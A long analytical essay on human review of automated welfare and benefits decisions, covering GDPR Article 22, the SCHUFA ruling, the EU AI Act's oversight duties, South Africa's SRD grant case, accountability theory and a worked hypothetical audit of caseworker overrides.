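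A caseworker who can confirm a refusal alone but needs her supervisor's approval to reverse one lacks the authority to change the decision. Her supervisor has that authority but sees only the cases she sends up. A competent reviewer knows the law and roughly what information the tool used. The Douglas County team lacked some of that knowledge when it attributed a score to a drink-driving charge that was not in the tool's data.

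The requirement to consider all the relevant data is easy to overlook. Suppose a claimant has savings of 10,400 and the limit is 10,000, but the law exempts money set aside for a funeral. If the file shows only total savings, even a reviewer with full authority and a law degree can only repeat the comparison with the limit. To review the case properly, she needs a way to find out what the money is for, and enough time to ask.

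### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case (C-634/21) about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

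The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It was also concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could then demand an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, but not from SCHUFA, which did. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects.

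The ruling concerns credit scores and contracts, but its reasoning applies fairly well to a benefits agency that buys risk scores from a company or receives them from another department. It applies less well when one agency both calculates the score and decides the claim, because that agency can explain both. Even so, the Court read "decision" broadly, and an agency would be unwise to assume that a caseworker's signature is enough to satisfy the law.

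The Court set no percentage for when a decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score. But the finding it relied on concerned poor scores, so the relevant figure for an agency is how often caseworkers depart from unfavourable recommendations. The overall override rate can obscure this figure because it also includes favourable recommendations.

In the British system for benefit advances, employees review flagged requests without knowing the risk score. An EU agency that copied this system would probably keep its refusals outside Article 22, because its caseworkers could not draw on the score. A claimant could still argue that the flag itself significantly affected her by delaying her money, though this would be hard to argue if the delay was only a day.

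### An agency that almost never overrides

Suppose caseworkers reverse 0.6 per cent of a tool's refusals. Are those refusals solely automated? The rate alone cannot answer this. Let $q$ be the share of refusals that are wrong and $d$ the share of wrong refusals that caseworkers notice and reverse. If they never reverse a correct refusal, the override rate for refusals is

$$r=q\,d$$

Two invented agencies can have the same rate for very different reasons.

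| Per 1,000 refusals | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 10 | 120 |
| Share that caseworkers reverse | 60% | 5% |
| Overrides | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 4 | 114 |

Agency A's caseworkers have a real influence on the result, although they rarely need to use it, while Agency B's have hardly any. To find out whether an agency is like A or B, an authority could review a random sample of confirmed refusals from scratch, or the agency could put some recommendations it knows to be wrong into a test queue. The glitch in Allegheny County's tool was an accidental test of this kind.

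Without such a test, a court would have to rely on working conditions. It could ask how long caseworkers spend on a file, whether they can contact the claimant, and whether reversing a refusal takes more effort than confirming it. The Polish employment counsellors, who could change a profile but had little time and had to justify each change, look more like Agency B. The ministry could have replied that counsellors influenced the profiles by choosing which answers to enter. That is true, but choosing from a fixed list is a weak substitute for deciding what help someone should get. (The GDPR applied only during the scheme's last year or so.)

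The significance of a low override rate also depends on the type of benefit. Under a fixed savings limit, a conscientious caseworker who finds the facts correct has to agree with a tool that applies the law correctly, so a very low override rate is desirable. The same rate is more suspicious where the law requires an individual assessment. An agency that always follows a tool in such cases may also be fettering its discretion.

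### The AI Act and public benefits

The GDPR regulates how an agency makes a decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates the tool itself, before anyone uses it on a claimant. Its high-risk uses include AI used by or for a public authority to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

A listed tool can avoid being classified as high-risk if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but a listed tool that profiles individuals is always high-risk. A model that estimates a person's chance of finding work to determine what help she can get would very probably be high-risk. It is less clear whether the listing covers a model that only selects claims for checking, or one that predicts danger to a child, since neither directly evaluates eligibility.

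Simple rule-based tools probably fall outside the AI Act. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, such as a tool that compares a claimant's savings with a threshold of 10,000. More elaborate rule-based tools may be covered, because an annex added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, has a category for AI based on expert systems. The result is slightly odd. A claimant refused benefits through a simple tool would have the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR but not the AI Act's safeguards, although she would lose the same amount of money if a more elaborate tool had been used.

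#### Oversight by design

The central duty in the EU's AI Act, as summarised in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is that high-risk systems must allow human oversight while in use. The company or agency that supplies the tool has to build this in. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and decide in any particular situation not to use the tool or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves suppliers some room for argument. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for benefits decisions.

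The agency that uses the tool has duties of its own under Articles 26 and 27:

- It must give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must monitor how the tool works, and suspend its use and alert the supplier if it finds a serious risk.
- It must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
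- It must tell people that it is using a high-risk tool to make or assist decisions about them.
- If it is a public body, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the tool, including how human oversight will work.

The requirement of "support" is a useful addition to the GDPR guidelines, because a caseworker with sixty files and no time may be unable to use the authority she has. The six-month period for keeping logs may be too short. If a claimant discovers an error a year later, or an appeal takes that long, the agency may have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law requires it to keep the file.

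Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an agency bases a decision on a high-risk tool's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a caseworker genuinely reviewed the case. It does not entitle her to a different decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

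#### Later dates and lighter duties

The rules for high-risk benefits tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation took effect six days earlier and postponed them by 16 months, on the ground that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready.

| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Applies |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for new benefits tools, including Articles 14, 26 and 27 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
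| The same duties for public authorities' existing tools | Compliance by 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, but practical effect doubtful |

An agency that introduces a tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone gets 32 months longer to comply than one that waits until December, so some agencies may hurry. They may also put off improving an old tool, because a significant change would make the duties apply sooner.

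Article 86 keeps its original start date because it lies outside the chapter that the legislators postponed. But it covers only high-risk tools, and the article that makes a listed tool high-risk does not apply until December 2027. If a claimant asks for an explanation now, she can cite the original date, but the agency has a fairly strong argument that its tool does not yet count as high-risk.

The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that they let agencies reuse parts of a data protection assessment in the assessment of fundamental rights. They also weakened a general duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This should matter less for high-risk tools, because Article 26 will separately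 require competent overseers.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South African judges have considered a system with much less human involvement. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults who cannot support themselves. About eight million people receive it, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The regulations required people to apply online. The social security agency, SASSA, then checked their details against government databases and had banks check their accounts.

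In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court judge Twala described how these checks went wrong. The bank check counted all the money that reached an applicant's account in a month, whatever it was for, and a total above R624 meant refusal. Both sides accepted that the databases, which included tax, student aid and unemployment insurance records, were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. A person could lose the grant because an old record still listed her.

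Suppose a woman's sister sent her R700 to buy school shoes for the sister's child. The bank check treated the money as the woman's income, and SASSA refused her application. She could appeal online to an independent tribunal, but the regulations barred her from submitting anything she had not given SASSA when she applied. The tribunal had the authority to reverse the refusal, but it had no way to learn what the money was for.

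Twala's judgment summarises a 2021 estimate cited by the campaigners who brought the case. SALDRU, a South African research unit, estimated that SASSA was wrongly rejecting 35 per cent of eligible applicants, or about 4.5 million of 13 million people, partly because SASSA's unemployment data were more than a year old. The estimate predates the 2022 regulations, so it does not show how often the later checks were wrong.

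#### The High Court judgment

On 23 January 2025, Twala ruled that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money that a person has a legal right to receive, so a gift for school shoes counts as neither. He declared the provisions for database and bank checks unconstitutional, ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices too, and removed the ban on new evidence in appeals. He also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and its income limit.

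The government argued that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, that bank records are the most reliable proof of means, and that a wider appeal could correct mistakes. Twala accepted the need for safeguards, but found that the government was keeping the bank check to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The argument about appeals has some force, since the woman with the shoes would probably win if she could explain the deposit, but she would have to wait for money she needs for food.

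The size of the harm is harder to establish. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes the fall in recipients to the digital application process. The same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so automation cannot account for the whole fall.

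Twala based his decision on the constitutional rights to equality and social security, and did not use South Africa's data protection rule on automated decisions. He criticised the bank check for being "fully automated", but its main defect was that it counted the wrong thing, so an official who added up the same deposits by hand would have refused the same people. Gaffley, whose organisation supports limits on such systems, accepts that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful.

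Twala also objected that the regulations gave officials "unfettered discretion" when the bank and database checks produced conflicting results about an applicant. He made no separate order on this point, presumably because he had already struck down both checks.

#### The appeal

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. The government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to allAfrica's *South Africa*. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills.

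The court had not ruled by 25 November 2026, when Damons reported that the government was holding back a planned basic income policy until the ruling. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so applicants cannot yet rely on the new definition of income. The appeal judges may examine automation more closely than Twala did. They admitted Gaffley's organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance, as a friend of the court. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) explains that the Center would address how algorithmic decisions affect the right to social security.

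### The grounds for an override

With the exceptions described above, the European rules on human review require a person who is able to depart from the tool's output, but they do not specify when that person should do so. Article 14 will require suppliers to provide software that lets a caseworker disregard an output "in any particular situation", but it does not give the caseworker power to pay someone whom the benefit statute excludes.

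A country could also copy Australia and forbid officials to replace the tool's result. The reviewer would then lack the authority that the GDPR guidelines require, and the decisions would probably count as solely automated. If so, the country would have to authorise solely automated decisions and provide safeguards. From December 2027, the ban could also conflict with the AI Act, if the Act required a new tool to let its overseer disregard the result.

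Article 14 includes a warning to overseers about relying too much on a tool, but none about overriding it for bad reasons. A caseworker who reverses refusals for Jesper but not for Ahmed may appear to be reviewing cases independently. Equality law forbids this discrimination, but an agency has to compare many files to find it, and may not hold data on ethnic background. The 2026 amendments help a little by letting organisations that use high-risk tools process such sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to their preamble, bias can come from the user's conduct as well as the tool. An agency could argue that the provision therefore covers comparing overrides, but it does not require the agency to compare them.

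An agency that fears a challenge under Article 22 might also press its caseworkers to override more often. Extra overrides that neither correct an error nor apply a legal exception make decisions worse, even if they make the review look more independent. In the savings case, a caseworker who checks the balance, asks about the funeral, finds no exception in the statute and confirms the refusal has reviewed the claim properly. If the statute has a hardship clause, she also has to decide whether a 1,500 funeral bill meets it, a question that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act answers.

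## Who answers for an override, and for the failure to make one

If a caseworker grants a claim that her tool rejected, and an auditor later finds the payment unlawful, somebody will ask her to explain the decision, which has her name on it. A colleague who lets the tool reject an eligible claimant may never hear of the case again.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined accountability narrowly. An actor is accountable to a forum if it has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a supervisor, or a body, such as a court.

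Bovens thought that an actor who faces no possible consequences is only supplying information, not being held accountable. He avoided the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still get a mistake corrected. By this standard, an agency that publishes its override rate is transparent, but it becomes accountable only when a specific person or body can demand an explanation of the figure. Requiring a supervisor's approval before an override is a form of control, whereas accountability concerns what someone has already done. People also change their behaviour in advance, however, because they expect to be judged.

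When a claimant is wrongly refused, outsiders may struggle to tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands.

| Actor | Contribution to the decision | Who can demand an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Follows or overrides the tool in one case | Supervisor, professional body |
| Manager | Sets caseloads and the procedure for overrides | Agency's leaders, internal auditors |
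| Agency | Chooses the tool and writes the instructions | Courts, ombudsman, audit office, minister |
| Software supplier | Turns the law or past data into recommendations | The agency under its contract, regulators |
| Legislature | Sets the limit and any hardship clause | Voters, and in some countries a constitutional court |

Courts and professional bodies judge an override by different standards, so a caseworker can satisfy one and fail the other. If a child protection worker sets aside a high risk score, a court will ask whether she had the power to do so, while her professional body will ask whether she assessed the family competently.

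Courts often hold the organisation responsible, which saves them from working out which official did what. Alternatively, the minister or agency head can answer for everything and then deal with subordinates. Bovens considers it morally better to judge each official by her own contribution. If a programmer typed 9,000 where the statute has 10,000, a caseworker who had no reason to suspect the error contributed very little to the wrong refusals. A caseworker who noticed the error and kept quiet contributed more, as did a manager who ignored a caseworker's warning.

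Claimants have the most trouble holding the supplier liable, because they have no contract with it. The EU proposed a directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that citizens' groups had already criticised the proposal for protecting commercial secrets. The proposal also excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave suppliers a reason to advertise a "human in the loop" however little that person did.

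Legislators answer to voters, but few voters have lost a benefit over funeral money. Legislators can also say that caseworkers should have used better judgment, while caseworkers say that the statute left them no choice.

### Why following the tool is safer

A wrong override can be traced to the caseworker who made it, but a caseworker who follows a wrong recommendation appears to have complied with the procedure. The chance of discovering an error also depends on whom it favoured, because a claimant who was wrongly refused may appeal, while one who benefited has no reason to.

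| Caseworker's mistake | Who might expose it | How the file makes her look |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides a correct refusal | An auditor | She departed from the tool |
| Follows a wrong refusal | The claimant, on appeal | She agreed with the tool |
| Overrides a correct grant | The claimant, on appeal | She departed from the tool |
| Follows a wrong grant | An auditor | She agreed with the tool |

Consider a caseworker who thinks only of her own position. Let $p$ be the probability, on what she knows, that the tool's refusal is wrong. Let $B_o$ be the blame she can expect for overriding a correct refusal, and $B_f$ the blame for following a wrong one. Each is the chance of discovery multiplied by the seriousness of the consequences. She will override if

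$$(1-p)\,B_o < p\,B_f, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{B_o}{B_o+B_f}$$

Suppose auditors find one in ten wrong payments and the caseworker's reprimand counts as 10 units of blame, so her expected blame for a wrong override is $B_o=1$. One in five wrongly refused claimants wins an appeal, but she receives only 1 unit of blame because she can point to the tool, so $B_f=0.2$. She will then override only if she is more than 83 per cent sure that the refusal is wrong. If the legal test is what is more likely than not, she should override whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure. Claimants whose cases fall between those two figures lose money because she is protecting herself from blame.

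Few caseworkers calculate like this, and some take risks for their clients, as Lene's caseworker did in Denmark. But under the formula, an agency has two remedies. It can increase $B_f$ by checking refusals that caseworkers let stand, and reduce $B_o$ by not punishing honest mistakes. Otherwise a caseworker who wants to help may prefer a workaround, because it doesn't put an override under her name.

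The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for those institutions, calls for a search for root causes after a failure, "not scapegoating", and says staff should be able to halt a system they suspect is faulty without fear of reprisal.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person in an automated system can protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they could barely control. The title compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

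One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

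Elish does not think operators are always wrongly blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered none. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer. She expects misplaced blame mainly right after a well-publicised accident, when the operator seems to have been in a position to prevent it.

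Suppose a tool refuses an injured man's claim because its programmers forgot that the law exempts compensation payments. One caseworker could override the refusal, but she has four minutes per case and sees only his total savings. Blaming her would be a good example of what Elish describes. Another caseworker has the compensation letter in front of her and knows about the exemption, but confirms the refusal to get through her list. She deserves some of the blame, even though the programmers made the first mistake. The power to override makes a caseworker responsible only if she also has the information and time to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar "tracing" test, under which responsibility requires a person who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it.

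Australia's aged care assessors have no power to change a level that the algorithm has set. This lack of control gives them a good defence, much as it did for the Therac-25 technicians, because an assessor can show an angry family the rule.

The assessor is more exposed to blame for the answers she enters. Reviews can apparently correct only those answers, so every successful review will count as an assessor's mistake, even if the algorithm weighs the answers badly. This is close to what Elish describes, though there is no evidence that assessors have taken public blame.

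The inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair found fault much higher up than the caseworkers. The harm emerged slowly and across thousands of files, so investigators had time to look beyond the nearest official. A child's death soon after a caseworker dismissed a report is more like Elish's accidents, so child protection workers probably face a greater risk of blame. They may also face extra work, since Saxena and Guha found that staff had to repair the disruption caused by tools the law required them to use.

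### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice or the Allegheny child welfare tool. The policies restricted solely automated decisions, stressed that officials keep their discretion, or required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot do what any of these three approaches requires.

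His evidence is that people are bad at telling good recommendations from bad ones. In London, police officers judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Even officials who think they are considering every factor may give extra weight to whatever the tool measures.

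Green also argues that the task itself is difficult. An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to spot the tool's errors. Judging a tool's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review when people criticised it. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a face recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green says that policymakers who trust a tool only because they expect many overrides should improve it or stop using it.

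#### What he proposes instead

Green would make agencies justify a tool before they use it. They would first ask whether any use of it is acceptable, then how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool could make most decisions that need little discretion, such as whether a person's savings exceed a limit. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, people should decide, and use the tool only if rigorous research shows that it helps.

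Under Green's proposal, an agency that relied on human oversight would have to prove that the oversight works, by testing the tool in a laboratory with members of the public and then with its own staff. It would keep monitoring afterwards, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green bases the proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

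In welfare, this would let a tool check the savings limit and leave a hardship clause to caseworkers, which is a sensible division. Green's advice to rewrite any algorithm that omits relevant criteria works less well for hardship, since nobody can list every kind in advance.

#### Replies

Green's evidence comes largely from courts, policing and experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Green's conclusion is therefore less certain for welfare offices, but defenders of oversight also have little evidence. The results of welfare studies are mixed. Staff in Allegheny County caught many miscalculated scores, as Green acknowledges, whereas Swedish caseworkers' overrides seem to have lowered employment.

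Wilson and colleagues support Green by citing Vaccaro and others' review of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses mainly in decision tasks. Working together improved results when the AI alone was no better than the people, and the losses were clearest when it was better. But this comparison does not show whether caseworkers do better with a tool than without one, as the Colorado child protection teams appear to have done.

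In *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue for oversight because a person can catch errors, respond to individual circumstances with empathy and, unlike a machine, be held liable. They accept that overseers may lack time or knowledge, but still prefer to have the extra safeguard. The liability argument is the weakest of the three, because making someone liable gives her no control over the tool. Without control, she is in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures she could not prevent.

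Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a more constructive reply in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They agree that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose adding further layers of oversight, so that some people watch individual outputs, others look for patterns across many cases and redesign the tool, and others enforce the law. Green used "human oversight" only for judgement at the moment of a decision, so the two positions are closer than they sound. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them identify unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether it prevented harm.

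Green's proposal depends on honest reports. Canada has required federal agencies to assess the impact of their automated decision systems since 2019, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) notes that the value of such assessments depends on institutions' incentives. An agency that has already bought a tool has a strong incentive to find that its staff can oversee it. It is also difficult to define what counts as proof. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that ordinary compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. Public approval would help only if the people approving the report could check it against records of what caseworkers did.

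### A record that others can check

A hypothetical statute sets a savings limit of 10,000. It exempts compensation for injuries, counts money saved for funerals, and lets a caseworker waive the limit if the claimant needs the money for medical treatment. A claimant has 10,400 and must soon pay 1,500 for an operation.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Not entitled", savings 10,400 | Whether the tool applied the law to the facts it had |
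| Decision | Entitled | Whether the caseworker overrode the tool |
| Direction | In the claimant's favour | Whether departures lean one way |
| Reason | Operation costing 1,500, hospital's estimate seen | Whether the fact is true |
| Legal basis | Medical hardship clause | Whether the caseworker had the power |
| Outcome | Paid the hospital two months later | Whether events bore out the reason |
| Appeal | None | Whether an independent body has examined the decision |

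The record should also identify the version of the tool and keep the original of every entry, so that workarounds show up. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, adds that an organisation should be able to show what the reviewer saw and whether she could have intervened. Without that evidence, nobody can later tell whether a caseworker ignored a letter or never received it.

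Agencies need to keep the same record when caseworkers follow a recommendation as when they override it. If agencies record only overrides, auditors will find only the mistakes of caseworkers who disagreed with the tool. Writing a full reason for every routine case would take too long, so agencies could ask for one only in a random sample of those cases.

### An invented quarterly audit

In one quarter, the tool recommends refusing 2,000 claims under this statute. The software assigns them at random to ten caseworkers. Every claimant's form includes a question about what the savings are for.

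| Source or purpose of the savings | Refusals recommended | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury compensation | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Funeral | 140 | 84 | 60% |
| Medical treatment | 400 | 193 | 48% |
| Anything else | 1,400 | 14 | 1% |
| All | 2,000 | 336 | 17% |

The first row suggests that the tool is faulty. All ten caseworkers overrode these refusals, citing the exemption as their legal basis, and the statute supports them. The agency has to answer for the error and can pursue the supplier under the contract. It must also reopen the 15 claims that caseworkers refused, and ask whether those caseworkers knew about the exemption.

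All ten caseworkers also overrode the tool on funerals, but this time the tool was right. The entries under "legal basis" are blank or cite a clause that does not apply. Caseworkers evidently consider the rule harsh, which the auditor can report to parliament. But 84 people have received money unlawfully, while 56 in the same position have not received any. Managers have to explain why they let these overrides become a custom.

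The 48 per cent rate for medical treatment is weak evidence against the tool, because the statute leaves those cases to caseworkers. The auditor therefore compares caseworkers, each of whom handled 20 claims from the ethnic majority and 20 from a minority.

| | Overrides, majority claimants | Overrides, minority claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Nine caseworkers together | 90 of 180 (50%) | 88 of 180 (49%) |
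| Tenth caseworker | 12 of 20 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

The tenth caseworker's overall rate, 15 out of 40, would not have attracted attention. Her gap between the two groups would arise by chance for about 8 in every 1,000 impartial caseworkers with the same total. But the auditor looked at ten people, so even if all ten were impartial, the chance of finding at least one gap this unlikely could be as high as 8 per cent, which is too high to accuse anyone.

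A second reviewer reads the tenth caseworker's 40 files with the names removed and finds that ten claimants in each group met the hardship clause. The caseworker must therefore have wrongly paid at least two people from the majority and wrongly refused at least seven from the minority, which is much better evidence of bias. She should still have a chance to explain. The minority claimants' documents may have been in a language she could not read, in which case the agency should have supplied a translator.

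The last row includes wrong refusals, even though it looks the least troubling. Caseworkers let 1,386 of these refusals stand. The auditor checks a random 140 and finds seven wrong, all because the tool had counted the same bank account twice. That suggests about 70 wrong refusals in the quarter, though the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from roughly 30 to 140. An audit confined to overrides would have missed these claimants, the largest group wrongly refused. Caseworkers share responsibility if the files contained bank statements they didn't read, but the fault lies with the agency and the tool if the files showed only a total.

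The EDPS treats a frequent need for human intervention as a sign of a deficient system. In this agency, that would be correct for compensation cases but not for funeral cases. This test would also miss the double counting, where the problem was that caseworkers rarely intervened.

### When reasons become formulaic

An audit like this depends on what caseworkers write, and they will learn which wording auditors accept. The Wisconsin staff taught new colleagues how to adjust children's ratings, and an office could just as easily teach them to write "exceptional hardship, all circumstances considered". The phrase takes seconds to paste and gives an auditor nothing to dispute, while a caseworker who writes that she was unsure supplies the evidence for a complaint against her.

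Menus of reasons for an override, like the categories Swedish caseworkers recorded, make overrides easy to count, but they also tempt caseworkers to choose whichever option needs the least explanation. Free text can capture an unusual case, but it takes longer to write and analyse. An agency could combine a short menu with one checkable fact, such as the date and amount of the hospital's estimate. It should ask for no more medical detail than the decision needs, since claimants and other officials may read the file.

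A caseworker who records the same reason many times may be sincere, since forty people with hospital bills will produce forty similar entries, all possibly true. A better test than repetition is whether the same phrase appears in cases with different outcomes. If "all circumstances considered" appears equally often in refusals and grants, it cannot have decided them, and the reviewer should go back to the files and ask the caseworker what did.
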